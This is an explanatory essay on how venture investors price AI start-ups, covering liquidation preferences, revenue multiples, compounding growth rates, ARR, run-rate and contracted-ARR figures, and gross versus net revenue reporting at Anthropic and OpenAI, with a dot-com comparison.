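# Growth rates as a measure of start-up value in AI investing, and the case that they crowd out measures of progress

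## How a start-up is priced and what a growth rate is

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares, hoping to sell those shares later for much more. The National Venture Capital Association, or NVCA (2026), the trade body of American venture firms, counts $320 billion of venture investment in the United States in 2025, 65 percent of which went to artificial intelligence (AI) companies. Many of these companies are new and lose money, so the usual ways of pricing a business work badly on them. To set a price, investors rely heavily on the growth rate, which is the percentage by which a company's revenue rises over a stated period, such as a week, a quarter or a year.

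### Funds and funding rounds

A venture firm invests mostly other people's money through a fund, which is legally a limited partnership. The firm is the general partner and picks the companies. The limited partners (pension funds, university endowments, sovereign wealth funds, rich families) supply most of the money and stay out of day-to-day decisions. The firm typically charges them an annual fee of 2 percent of the money they commit and keeps about 20 percent of the profits.

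A fund has a fixed life, usually ten years with an option to add one or two. The firm spends roughly the first three to five years buying shares, and it has to turn them into cash by the end because investors such as pension funds need cash to make their own payments. Start-ups seldom pay dividends, so the cash has to come from an "exit", in which the company lists on a stock exchange (an initial public offering, or IPO), another company buys it, or another investor buys the fund's shares.

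That timetable is tight. NVCA puts the median time from a company's first venture funding to its IPO at 7.85 years, a record, so a fund that first invests in a company in its third year would typically wait until about year eleven for the IPO. Extensions, once the exception, are now routine, and NVCA quotes one limited partner with funds as old as 20 years. Even so, the fund needs companies whose shares it can sell within about a decade for much more than it paid, whether or not those companies have earned much by then.

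A start-up raises money in "rounds", by creating new shares and selling them. In NVCA's example, a fund invests $10 million at a "pre-money" valuation of $40 million. If the founders and staff hold 4 million shares, each share is priced at $10, and the fund's $10 million buys 1 million new ones. The company then has 5 million shares at $10 each, for a "post-money" valuation of $50 million, and the fund owns a fifth of the company. The founders hold as many shares as before but a smaller part of the company, and they are betting that the money will raise the company's value by enough to more than make up for that.

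Rounds have names that roughly follow a company's age: seed, Series A, Series B and so on. In 2025 the median pre-money valuation of an American start-up was $16 million at seed, $49 million at Series A and $147 million at Series B.

### Why a headline valuation is not the market value

When a newspaper reports that a start-up is "worth $1 billion", the figure is nearly always the post-money valuation, which is the price of the newest share multiplied by the total number of shares. This calculation works fairly well for a listed company with one class of share and thousands of buyers and sellers a day. It is less reliable for a start-up, which sells shares to a handful of buyers once every year or two, and those buyers usually get shares with better terms than everyone else's.

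New investors typically get preferred shares, while founders and employees hold common shares. The basic protection on preferred shares is the liquidation preference, which entitles holders to get their investment back before common shareholders receive anything. Suppose the $50 million company above does badly and is sold for $20 million. The fund's one-fifth stake would be worth $4 million without the preference, but with it the fund takes $10 million. The holders of the other 4 million shares split the remaining $10 million, so they get $2.50 a share against the fund's $10. (With "participating" preferred shares, the fund would take its $10 million plus a fifth of the rest, for a total of $12 million.) The headline valuation is based on $10 for all 5 million shares, although the fund agreed to that price only for shares with this protection.

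Gornall and Strebulaev (2017), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, measured the error for 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They read the share terms in the companies' legal filings and valued each class of share separately. The reported valuations were 48 percent above fair value on average, and the common shares were overvalued by 56 percent. After the correction, 65 of the 135 companies were valued below $1 billion. Beyond a simple preference, 30 percent of the companies had put their recent investors ahead of all other investors, and 15 percent had guaranteed them a return at the IPO.

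Those fair values come from a model, and the paper was last revised in 2019, before the AI boom. *Do Investors Overvalue Startups?*, by Ayako Yasuda and colleagues, also relies on a model but reaches a similar figure using the values that mutual funds report. Funds that own junior start-up shares report them at 43 percent above modelled fair value, which is close to the price of the most senior shares. These professional investors take much the same shortcut as the newspapers. The stock market offers a rougher check. According to NVCA, two-thirds of the unicorns that went public in 2025 did so below their last private valuation, though some of that gap may reflect prices that investors agreed to in the 2021 boom.

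AI companies have lately complicated pricing further by raising a single round at two valuations. Starcloud, which wants to build data centres in space, announced in March 2026 that it had raised $170 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion. The venture firm Benchmark had bought the first part of that round days earlier at a valuation of $250 million, according to two unnamed sources in Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream*. Similarly, Aaru, which simulates user behaviour for market research, announced a $1 billion valuation while its lead investor invested at $450 million, according to StrictlyVC's *openai files not so confidentially to go public*.

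The jump in price is sometimes fair. Louis Lehot, a deal lawyer writing in Foley's *The Art of the Two-Step*, defends a higher second price when something material happened in between, such as a large new customer commitment. It is hard to say how common the practice is. Lehot cites data from Carta, which keeps share registers for start-ups, showing 20 such deals in six to twelve months, compared with the 15,352 American venture deals that NVCA counts for 2025. One investor told Newcomer that about a quarter of the deals he had seen in recent months worked this way. He may well see the most competitive deals, and Carta may well miss some, so the true share probably lies between the two.

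### What the price should measure

Behind the negotiated price there is a standard answer to the question of what a company is worth: all the cash it will produce for its owners in future, with later cash counting for less. Kurz, Stricker and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model*, give the usual formula, which written out in full is:

V = CF₁/(1 + r) + CF₂/(1 + r)² + … + CFₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ + TV/(1 + r)ⁿ

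V is the value today. CF₁ is the cash the company is expected to produce in the first year after costs and investments, CF₂ is the cash in the second year, and so on up to year n, where the detailed forecast stops. TV, the terminal value, is a single figure for everything after that. The discount rate r is the yearly return that investors require for waiting and bearing risk. At 10 percent, $100 million due in ten years is worth about $39 million now, and at 15 percent about $25 million. The company's durable value is this sum taken over its whole life, including the years after its early period of rapid growth.

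There is little dispute about the formula, but its inputs are hard to estimate for a start-up. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, writes in his textbook chapter *Valuing Young or Start-Up Firms* that analysts normally draw on a company's current accounts, its past record, and other companies like it. A start-up's accounts show losses, its record covers only a year or two, and it often has no true equivalent. Damodaran insists that the principle still holds and that only the estimation gets harder. That's right as far as it goes, but the estimation can get so hard that the answer depends almost entirely on the analyst's guesses.

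Even for a company as large as OpenAI, the guesses can vary widely. Its March 2026 funding round valued it at $852 billion, when it was taking in about $2 billion a month. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, ran the formula backwards to find the revenue that would justify that price. With a discount rate of 15 percent, and assuming the business eventually keeps 25 percent of its revenue as free cash, OpenAI would need yearly revenue of $1.32 trillion by the tenth year. With a discount rate of 10 percent and a cash share of 40 percent, it would need $347 billion. In the first calculation, about three-quarters of the value comes from cash that arrives after year ten, a period for which nobody has data.

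### The revenue multiple

Investors therefore take a shortcut. In the traditional "venture capital method", as Damodaran's chapter explains it, the investor forecasts a company's profit in the year it might go public, multiplies that by the price-to-profit ratio of similar listed companies, and discounts the result back to today. In his example, an invented software firm called InfoSoft will earn a profit of $4 million in three years. Listed software firms trade at 25 times profit, so InfoSoft should then fetch $100 million. An investor who wants a 30 percent annual return would pay $45.5 million for it now.

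The valuation depends heavily on the required return. In the lecture slides *Valuing and Pricing Young and Start-Up Firms*, Damodaran gives typical targets of 50 to 70 percent for the youngest companies. At 60 percent, InfoSoft would be worth only $24 million. He also points out that the method avoids forecasting the distant future by ending the forecast early and using other companies' current prices to estimate the value of the remaining years.

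Many AI companies have no profit to forecast, so investors use revenue instead. The revenue multiple is the valuation divided by yearly revenue. A company valued at $1 billion with yearly revenue of $20 million has a multiple of 50. Kurz and colleagues describe such multiples as the dominant way of valuing private AI firms in practice. By Peterson's figures, OpenAI's multiple was 35.5 in March 2026, and its rival Anthropic, valued at $965 billion in May, had a multiple of at most about 20.5. He offers these figures only as rough context, partly because companies count revenue in different ways, which changes the multiple.

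Valuing a start-up with a multiple is quick, and the arithmetic is easy to check. But the multiple comes from market prices, so the valuation repeats any mistakes in them. Damodaran's example is the year 2000, when small listed internet firms traded at 80 times revenue. A venture investor who assumed that a start-up would later sell at that ratio would have paid far too much.

Arguments over the right multiple are mostly about the growth rate, because a multiple of 50 is hard to justify without assuming fast growth. If the company with $20 million of revenue triples it two years running, it will have $180 million, and the $1 billion price will be less than 6 times revenue. If revenue grows by 30 percent a year instead, it will be about $34 million after two years, and the price will still be nearly 30 times revenue.

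### Growth rates and compounding

A growth rate is the increase in revenue over a period divided by the revenue at the start. A company whose revenue goes from $20 million to $60 million in a year has grown by 200 percent. People in the business also call this "tripling" or "3x", which is easy to mistake for 300 percent growth.

A growth rate is also different from an amount of growth. In *Startup = Growth*, Graham (2012), a founder of the start-up school and investor Y Combinator, complains of founders who answer a question about their growth rate with "about a hundred new customers a month". If a company keeps adding 100 customers a month, its growth rate falls as it gets larger, from 100 percent a month when it has 100 customers to 10 percent when it has 1,000.

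A steady growth rate, on the other hand, adds a larger amount each week, because the percentage applies to a total that includes all earlier growth. At 5 percent a week, revenue after a year is 1.05 to the power of 52, or about 12.6, times the starting revenue. Simply adding up the 52 weekly rates would give growth of 260 percent, or 3.6 times the starting revenue. The table applies Graham's yearly figures to a company that starts with revenue of $1,000 a month.

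| Weekly growth rate | Revenue after a year, as a multiple of the start | $1,000 a month becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7 | $1,700 |
| 2% | 2.8 | $2,800 |
| 5% | 12.6 | $12,600 |
| 7% | 33.7 | $33,700 |
| 10% | 142.0 | $142,000 |

Graham calls growth of 5 to 7 percent a week good for a company going through Y Combinator's programme, and 10 percent exceptional. Because growth compounds, a company that starts with revenue of $1,000 a month will take in $7,900 a month after four years if it grows at 1 percent a week, and $25 million a month if it grows at 5 percent.

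The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only as long as the growth rate lasts, and a rate on a tiny base is very weak evidence that it will. The company that went from $1,000 to $12,600 a month needed $11,600 of new monthly revenue, which a single business customer might supply. To grow at the same rate, a company with $20 million a year would need about $233 million of new yearly revenue. At 10 percent a week, the rate in the bottom row of the table, $1,000 a month would become more than $400 billion a month after four years, which no company achieves. A very high rate in a company's first months mostly shows that it started near zero and that somebody has begun to pay.

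### Growth as a proxy

A proxy is an easily observed quantity that people use in place of one that matters but is hard to observe. For a start-up that does not charge yet, Graham calls growth in active users a "reasonable proxy" for growth in revenue, because revenue will probably be some constant multiple of users. Damodaran's chapter describes how analysts in the early years of the internet compared companies by their market value per website visitor. This assumed that visitors would bring revenue and that revenue would bring profit, and he writes that all too often the analysts neither stated nor tested those assumptions.

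Investors who judge an AI company by its growth rate use a proxy in the same sense. They can see this quarter's revenue and last quarter's, but they want to know about cash that may arrive in ten or twenty years. One question is whether the companies that grow fastest now will later produce the most cash. Another is what an AI company does, and what it stops doing, when its next funding round depends on its growth rate. Companies know which measure investors use and can act to raise it, as a website priced by its visitors could by buying visitors with advertising.

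## Which revenue is growing

A growth rate compares two revenue figures, and a start-up can choose among several kinds of revenue to report. In the same month, a company may truthfully put its yearly revenue at $5 million or $12 million, depending on what it counts. Anyone comparing growth rates has to know which kind each company used, and whether it used the same kind for both figures.

### Revenue in the accounts

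Recognised revenue, the revenue in a company's financial statements, is the most strictly defined figure. American companies usually prepare those statements under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), whose revenue standard is ASC 606. Roughly, a company recognises revenue when it delivers what the customer is paying for, which may be long after it sends the bill. If a customer pays $120,000 in January for a year's subscription, the company recognises $10,000 each month. It recognises usage charges, such as a fee for each question a customer sends to an AI model, as the usage happens. A signed contract for software adds no recognised revenue until the customer can use the software.

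Anthropic had to produce figures of this kind for the IPO prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Revenue was $4.731 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.555 billion in the second. A week after filing, Anthropic amended the prospectus to add third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion.

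American rules require an independent auditor to check the annual accounts in a prospectus. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's accounts for the first nine months of 2026 were unaudited. Those nine months account for nearly nine-tenths of all the revenue Anthropic has reported. When a company grows this fast, most of its revenue is too recent to have been audited, even in its prospectus.

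### Recurring revenue and run rates

When a start-up's sales double every few months, last year's accounts are badly out of date, so founders and investors use figures that extrapolate recent sales to a full year. Accounting rules don't define these figures, and companies calculate them differently.

Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of subscriptions and contracts that are live and expected to renew. It suits ordinary business software, where a customer pays a fixed fee and often stays for years. Contracted ARR (CARR) adds the yearly value of signed contracts that are not yet live or paying. Run-rate revenue is revenue from a short recent period, such as a month, scaled up to a full year, whether or not that revenue will recur.

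Suppose a company billed $1.0 million in its latest month, with $0.4 million from subscriptions, $0.4 million from metered usage, and $0.2 million from one-off pilots (paid trials that end after a few weeks). Its best day brought in $60,000. It has also signed contracts worth $3 million a year that have not yet started.

| Measure | Calculation | Yearly figure |
|---|---|---|
| ARR | $0.4 million of subscriptions × 12 | $4.8 million |
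| Contracted ARR | $4.8 million + $3 million signed but not live | $7.8 million |
| Run-rate revenue | $1.0 million × 12 | $12 million |
| Run rate from the best day | $60,000 × 365 | $21.9 million |

None of these figures is the company's revenue for the past year, which would be about $7.5 million if revenue matched billings and grew by 10 percent a month.

Each figure is true under its own label, but switching labels can make revenue appear to grow. If the company reports its ARR in one announcement and its run rate in the next, it shows growth of 150 percent without a new sale. If it then switches to the figure based on its best day, it shows about another 82 percent. At a revenue multiple of 50, the first switch would raise the company's valuation from $240 million to $600 million.

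The definition of ARR is also imprecise. A customer who has spent about the same amount on usage every month for a year looks a lot like a subscriber, and a company that counts all its usage revenue as recurring would report ARR of $9.6 million. That may be fair for some customers and quite wrong for others, and an outsider can't tell which from the total.

### How Anthropic's run rate compares with its accounts

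In May 2026, Reuters Breakingviews columnist Karen Kwok reported how Anthropic calculates its run rate, as quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage, multiplies them by 13 to cover 364 days, and adds 12 times a month's subscription fees. OpenAI also multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. Four weeks always contain the same number of weekends, so the result is steadier than one based on calendar months.

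Annualising usage in this way is reasonable because customers who pay by usage have promised nothing for the year ahead, so Anthropic has no contract values to add up. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. A strict ARR figure would exclude their spending, while a loose one would make it look more secure than it is.

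Anthropic left its latest run rate blank when it amended the prospectus on November 2. On November 10 it reported a run rate of about $81 billion as of October 31. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, calculates that the run rate was about $71 billion a month earlier, so it had risen by roughly 14 percent.

These numbers can be checked against the accounts, which show third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion, or $67.8 billion a year. The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* reports that Anthropic had told investors its run rate passed $65 billion by the end of July, and Ehsan calculates that it reached $71 billion at the end of September. The accounting figure falls between the two, about where it should be for a company that grew throughout the quarter, so the run rate seems to have described Anthropic's revenue well. It was also available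 sooner, since the press reported the July figure in August and the third-quarter accounts came out in November.

Even an accurate run rate differs from a year's revenue, and for Anthropic the difference is huge. The table compares four measures with $1.02 trillion, the value of the company's shares at the top of the price range in its November filing. The figure for the last twelve months combines the accounts for nine months of 2026 with the final quarter of 2025.

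| Measure of Anthropic's yearly revenue | Amount | Revenue multiple at $1.02 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised revenue, twelve months to September 30 | $35.3 billion | 28.9 |
| Third-quarter recognised revenue × 4 | $67.8 billion | 15.0 |
| Run rate at September 30 | $71 billion | 14.4 |
| Run rate at October 31 | $81 billion | 12.6 |

An investor who thinks 13 times revenue is reasonable and 29 times is absurd could judge the same shares either way, depending on which revenue figure they use. The run rate probably better predicts Anthropic's revenue over the coming year, provided that customers keep spending at least as much as they do now, which no accounting method can confirm.

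According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic warns that the run rate rests on internal data that no outsider has verified, is not a forecast, and may differ materially from actual revenue. Ehsan adds that holiday usage can affect it and that it may include charges to customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage policies. Anthropic also expects run-rate growth to slow, possibly sharply.

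### A run rate from a holiday

The shorter the period behind a run rate, the more one unusual day can change it. In early December 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said advertising in ChatGPT was running at $3 billion a year after a spike on Cyber Monday, November 30. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate had been $2 billion before the holiday period.

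A rate of $2 billion a year is about $5.5 million a day. Suppose Cyber Monday brought in three times that, and every other day was normal. A run rate based on the latest 28 days would rise from $2 billion to only $2.14 billion. It would be about $2.6 billion if based on the latest seven days, and $6 billion if based on Cyber Monday alone. A jump to $3 billion therefore suggests a short window, heavy spending over much of the holiday season, or an enormous Cyber Monday.

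Some of the rise could well be lasting growth. The advertising business was at $1 billion in August, so it had already doubled before the holidays, and $3 billion may be normal by the spring. But retailers pay more for advertisements in late November than at almost any other time of year, and multiplying a month of that spending by twelve assumes it will continue all year. A comparison with the same weeks of the previous year would normally correct for this, but ChatGPT's advertising is too new for one.

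### Contracted revenue presented as recurring revenue

A run rate is extrapolated from past sales. Contracted ARR also includes money that customers have agreed to pay later, often on conditions. Palazzolo's *The New Fake Math of AI Startup ARR* describes AI start-ups pitching investors on revenue that could come from signed contracts once the start-ups deliver the product, and even on their "sales pipeline", the deals they are still trying to close.

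On April 17, 2026, Scott Stevenson, who founded the legal software company Spellbook, publicly called contracted ARR "a huge scam in AI startups", according to *How AI Startups Hallucinate Their Revenue Metrics* by lesbarclays. He complained that companies sign contracts whose payments come mostly in the later years, then report those later payments as today's recurring revenue.

In a hypothetical contract, a customer agrees to pay $350,000 in the first year, $700,000 in the second and $1 million in the third, with a right to cancel after the first. The start-up adds $1 million to its "ARR" on the day of signing, although the customer has committed to only $350,000 and may not have paid any of it yet. If the start-up keeps signing such contracts, new ones will arrive before the old ones reach their reported value, and its "ARR" will stay above the money coming in for as long as sales keep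 rising.

Stevenson modelled a company that follows this course. According to Arnon, in *Contracted ARR considered harmful*, by the fifth quarter the modelled company was announcing about $100 million of "ARR" on about $35 million of revenue that generated cash. Arnon adds that such three-year contracts very likely have exit clauses. The model shows that the method can inflate revenue almost threefold, but not how many companies use it. Stevenson also runs an AI start-up, so he has an obvious reason to resent rivals with inflated figures.

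Contracted ARR is a reasonable measure when reported under its own name. A hospital or bank may take six months to connect a new AI product to its systems, so a start-up that has just signed five such customers is in a better position than its ARR suggests. An investor would want to know that, as well as when each contract goes live, what the customer pays in the first year, and whether the customer can cancel. A single total labelled "ARR" doesn't show any of this.

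### Gross and net

Start-ups also differ in how much of a sale they count as revenue when they sell through another company. AI companies sell a good deal of their work through the big cloud providers (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), which bill the customer and keep part of the money. An AI company that reports gross revenue counts everything the customer pays, while one that reports net revenue counts only the part it receives. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud provider keeps $20, revenue is $100 gross or $80 net. Profit is the same either way, because a company that reports the full $100 also reports the provider's $20 as an expense.

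Under ASC 606, a company must report revenue gross if it is the principal in the sale, meaning that it controls the service before the customer gets it, and net if it is an agent that arranges for someone else to provide the service. To determine which it is, it helps to ask who is responsible if the service fails and who sets the price. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, the accounting professor Francine McKenna emphasizes who controls the relationship with the client and who must ultimately deliver the product.

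Anthropic considers itself the principal when a customer buys its Claude models through a cloud provider, and it reports these sales gross. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that the company's prospectus does the same. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for sales on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and counts only its own share. Neither approach is necessarily wrong. McKenna says two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator.

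In August 2026, news reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $68 billion. On October 8, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently told prospective investors that the figure was approaching $50 billion. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the $68 billion included the gross revenue of OpenAI's partners, to allow a more direct comparison with Anthropic, and that the newer figure was net.

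The Nasdaq index fell 1.25 percent that day, its biggest drop since mid-August. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, fell 8 percent, Oracle 5.5 percent and Nvidia 2.9 percent. The report was probably not the only cause, because the Nasdaq and the broader S&P 500 had both opened lower before it came out, though they fell faster afterwards. If the source was right, OpenAI's customers were spending no less than people had thought, but investors still had reason to react. Oracle has contracts with OpenAI worth many billions of dollars, and OpenAI has to pay its suppliers out of the money it keeps, so the net figure is the one that matters to Oracle's shareholders.

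Switching between gross and net reporting changes OpenAI's revenue much more than Anthropic's. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would cut its revenue by only 6 to 10 percent. At the time, Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than $65 billion and OpenAI's was heading for more than $40 billion, so Anthropic would still have led by roughly $19 billion to $21 billion. OpenAI's gross total of $68 billion is 36 percent more than its net total of $50 billion. The difference is likely larger for OpenAI because it counts only a 20 percent cut of Azure sales, according to The Decoder, so gross reporting would multiply that part of its revenue by five. If those terms still applied, the $18 billion gap would correspond to about $22.5 billion of Azure sales, of which OpenAI was counting $4.5 billion. This estimate is rough, partly because the two totals are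 about two months apart.

Gross and net revenue grow at the same rate if a company keeps the same accounting method and partners account for a constant share of its sales. The rates differ when the mix of direct and partner sales changes. Suppose a model maker sells $100 million directly and $100 million through a cloud provider that passes on 20 percent. Its gross revenue is $200 million and its net revenue is $120 million. The next year, direct sales are flat and cloud sales triple to $300 million. Gross revenue doubles to $400 million, while net revenue rises by a third to $160 million. Both growth rates are correct, but the net rate is the better guide for an investor who wants to know how much more money the company has to spend.

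Uniqus' *Built on Borrowed Intelligence* explains that start-ups building products on other companies' models face the same accounting question. They may be principals that sell a finished product, or agents that give customers access to somebody else's model. If a customer pays a start-up $100 and $60 of it goes to the model maker, the start-up reports revenue of $100 (gross) if it is a principal or $40 (net) if it is an agent. The model maker also reports the $60, so if the start-up reports gross, adding up the AI industry's revenue would count that $60 twice.

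### The dot-com precedent

Investors argued about a similar question in the late 1990s, when internet companies without profits sold shares at high multiples of revenue. The best-known case is Priceline, a website where customers named their own price for airline tickets and hotel rooms. It reported $152 million in revenue for one quarter, counting everything its customers had paid, but had $18 million left after paying the airlines and hotels. Bowen, Davis and Rajgopal (2002) retell the case in *Determinants of Revenue Reporting Practices for Internet Firms*, using press reports of the time. According to one in the *Washington Post*, analysts took fast revenue growth as "a proxy for future financial success".

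Bowen and colleagues call revenue "grossed-up" when a company reports it gross although the substance of the sale calls for net. They also studied barter, in which two websites swapped advertising space and each booked the value of its own space as revenue and an equal amount as expense. Neither practice changes profit, so a company gains little from them unless somebody is judging it by its revenue, and their use is therefore evidence about its motives.

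They looked only at listed internet companies that had the opportunity to report such revenue, and compared those that did with those that didn't. Companies that used either practice were burning cash faster, so they would need new investors sooner, and individual investors discussed their shares more on the message boards of Motley Fool, a popular investment website. They also found that the practices were common among companies selling to consumers but less widespread overall than the press had suggested. These are associations, and a company that burns cash quickly may differ from others in ways that also affect its accounting. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if companies inflate revenue when they need to raise money from people who look at revenue.

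Davis (2002), in *The Value Relevance of Revenue for Internet Firms*, found that share prices responded strongly to revenue announcements, even after accounting for profit. For companies with grossed-up or barter revenue, the link between revenue and share price weakened after the crash of April 2000, which suggests that investors had given such revenue more credit before the crash. Davis also found that investors valued these companies' revenue more highly when the companies had a larger following of individual investors.

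In October 1999, before the crash, the SEC's chief accountant, Lynn Turner, sent the American accounting standards board a list of twenty accounting issues at internet companies (Turner 1999, *Letter From the Chief Accountant*). The first issue, which had the highest priority, was whether companies should report revenue gross or net. The SEC staff said this mattered more than usual because investors often valued internet shares by revenue. The list also covered companies that gave away a free month of service, booked it as a sale at full price, and recorded the discount as a marketing expense. The staff wanted them to subtract the discount from revenue. The standard-setters issued new guidance in response, and later replaced it with the principal-or-agent test in ASC 606.

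Model makers such as Anthropic produce the service they sell, whereas Priceline sold seats on other companies' planes. By Axios's figure, reporting gross rather than net revenue adds about a tenth at most to Anthropic's total, while Priceline's reported revenue was more than eight times what it kept. A start-up is more like Priceline if it passes most of its customers' money on to a model maker and counts all of it in its own growth.

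### What the law requires, and who sees the books

The rules on non-GAAP figures depend mainly on whether a company's shares are publicly traded. Under the SEC's Regulation G, a public company that publishes a non-GAAP financial measure has to show the closest GAAP figure beside it and explain the difference. The rule excludes operating statistics such as customer numbers, and companies often treat ARR as one. Under SEC guidance from 2020, companies should define these statistics clearly, explain how they calculate them, and consider disclosing any change of method and its effects. A listed company that moved from ARR to run rate between two reports would be expected to tell its shareholders.

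In 2022 guidance, the SEC's staff also said that a revenue figure could mislead investors if it counts sales gross where GAAP calls for net, or the reverse. OpenAI's $68 billion might have met that description if OpenAI had been a listed company and had published the figure itself. OpenAI was private, so Regulation G did not apply.

Private start-ups have far more freedom because they generally don't have to publish accounts, and no rule sets how they calculate ARR. The main legal limit is the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which forbids false or misleading statements about important facts in the sale of any security, including shares in a private company. A founder who labels a figure as contracted ARR and explains to investors what it contains is fairly safe, but calling the same figure "ARR" without explanation risks breaking the rule.

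Defenders of the looser measures reply that investors rarely depend on the headline revenue figure. An investor who leads a funding round can usually ask for customer contracts, invoices and bank statements, and recalculate revenue by whatever method they trust. Venture capitalists told Palazzolo that much of their job is this kind of detective work. This is a good answer for lead investors, but it helps less when several firms are competing for the deal and have only a few days to decide.

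That answer is weaker for everyone else who hears the number, because they normally see only the announcement. They include job candidates weighing an offer of shares, customers wondering whether the supplier will still exist in three years, and other founders, whose own investors may then ask why their companies are growing more slowly.

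## Why venture investors judge companies by growth

Once a lead investor has a revenue figure it trusts, it wants to know how fast that figure is rising. "Growth is the primary hurdle for venture," according to Carta's *7 Years to 100M ARR Used to Be Gold Now Its Bronze*.

The argument for judging start-ups by growth has four premises. A few companies earn most of a fund's return. Companies that became very large grew very fast at some stage. Revenue growth is one of the few facts about a young company that an outsider can check. Growth also affects the price at exit more than any other input. Someone who accepts all four premises has good reason to rank start-ups by growth rate, but each premise has a weak point.

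### Premise 1: a few companies earn most of a fund's return

Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies. Twelve fail and return nothing, seven return twice the investment, and one returns 50 times. The fund invests $100 million and gets back $320 million, of which $250 million comes from one company. Without that company the fund would have lost money, whereas turning one of the failures into another modest success would have added only $10 million.

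The numbers are invented, but real start-ups are about as unequal. Y Combinator's winter 2009 group had 16 companies, including Airbnb. *Generative AI is not causing YCombinator companies to grow more quickly*, an analysis of start-up valuations, puts Airbnb's value two years later at $1.9 billion in 2025 dollars. Even if the other 15 had been worthless, the average company in the group would have been worth about $119 million. Graham argues that people who think start-ups are a fraud are looking at the median company, which usually goes nowhere, while investors look at the average.

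AI companies show the same pattern at a much larger scale. In November 2026 the venture firm Bessemer and the publication Newcomer released the AI 100, a list of leading private AI companies. Buchanan (2026) reports in *The Top Private AI-Native Companies Are Worth Over $3.5+ Trillion Combined* that the top ten account for 70 percent of the list's total value of $3.6 trillion. The average company is worth $36 billion and the median $9.3 billion.

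In *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019) surveyed 885 investors at 681 firms. The average firm looks at 200 companies a year and invests in four. Firms that focus on young companies require an average return of 7.5 times their money, compared with 3.2 times for firms that focus on older ones. Investors therefore depend most on extreme outcomes when they have the least information about a company.

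Even an extreme outcome gives a fund a high return only if the fund invested at a low enough price. If a fund invests at a valuation of $50 million, the company has to reach $2.5 billion for the fund to make 50 times its money, assuming later share sales don't shrink its stake. At a valuation of $500 million, the company has to reach $25 billion. When many investors use the same visible sign, such as fast growth, to look for the same few companies, they bid up the price, and the advantage of finding a winner can disappear. The AI 100 figures show that company value is concentrated, but not necessarily that returns are.

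The premise is also about a fund with 20 companies, whereas an employee whose savings are in one company's shares has much less reason to like long shots.

### Premise 2: companies that became very large grew very fast at some stage

Venture investors judge companies by growth partly because a small company has to grow quickly to become large within the life of a fund, which is roughly ten years. A company with $2 million of revenue would have to grow by an average of 86 percent a year to reach $1 billion in that time. At 30 percent a year, it would reach less than $28 million.

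Graham describes the growth of a successful start-up as an S-curve. Growth is slow while the founders work out what to make, fast once they have found it, and slow again when the company nears the limits of its market. The steepness and length of the fast phase determine how large the company becomes. Anthropic's fast phase has been about as steep as any on record. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the company's quarterly revenue rose from $197 million to about $16.9 billion in seven quarters, which works out to average growth of 89 percent a quarter.

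Fast growth may also help a company eventually become large. The venture firm N47 argues in *Why "triple, triple, double, double, double is dead" misses the point* (2025) that a new technology opens a market for a limited time, after which it becomes much harder to take customers from established companies. The leader in each category then gets most of the revenue, staff and profit. Graham adds that slow-growing companies are in particular danger where there are network effects, meaning that a product becomes more useful as more people use it.

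N47 complicates this account with the example of Microsoft, which went public in 1986 with $197 million of revenue and grew every year until 2008, when it had about $60 billion. Its growth over that period averaged only about 30 percent a year. Microsoft had presumably grown faster when it was smaller, but nearly all of its 2008 revenue came from 22 years of growth at an average rate that many of today's AI investors would consider too low.

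The more basic problem is that many companies that failed also grew fast. The premise is drawn from companies already known to be giants, but an investor has to choose among fast growers without knowing which will become giants. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 start-ups, 10 become giants. All 10 grew very fast early on, but so did 190 of the others, so a fast grower has only a 5 percent chance of becoming a giant.

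That 5 percent is still five times the chance for a start-up picked at random, and it may be enough for a fund. If a giant returns 50 times the investment and every other company returns nothing, a 1 percent chance of picking a giant returns half the money on average, and a 5 percent chance returns two and a half times the money. Investing in fast growers can therefore make sense even if a very high share of them fail. But it depends on how many fail, which nobody can learn from a sample that includes only winners.

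### Premise 3: revenue growth is a fact that outsiders can check

In a survey by Gompers and colleagues, venture investors said that fewer than 30 percent of their companies meet the founders' projections. A fifth of the venture firms don't forecast cash flows, and among those that focus on young companies the share is 31 percent. Almost half of the investors said they often decide by gut feeling.

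Past revenue is attractive evidence because investors can check it. It also shows that customers will pay, which praise from test users does not. If revenue keeps rising, either more customers are paying or existing customers are spending more.

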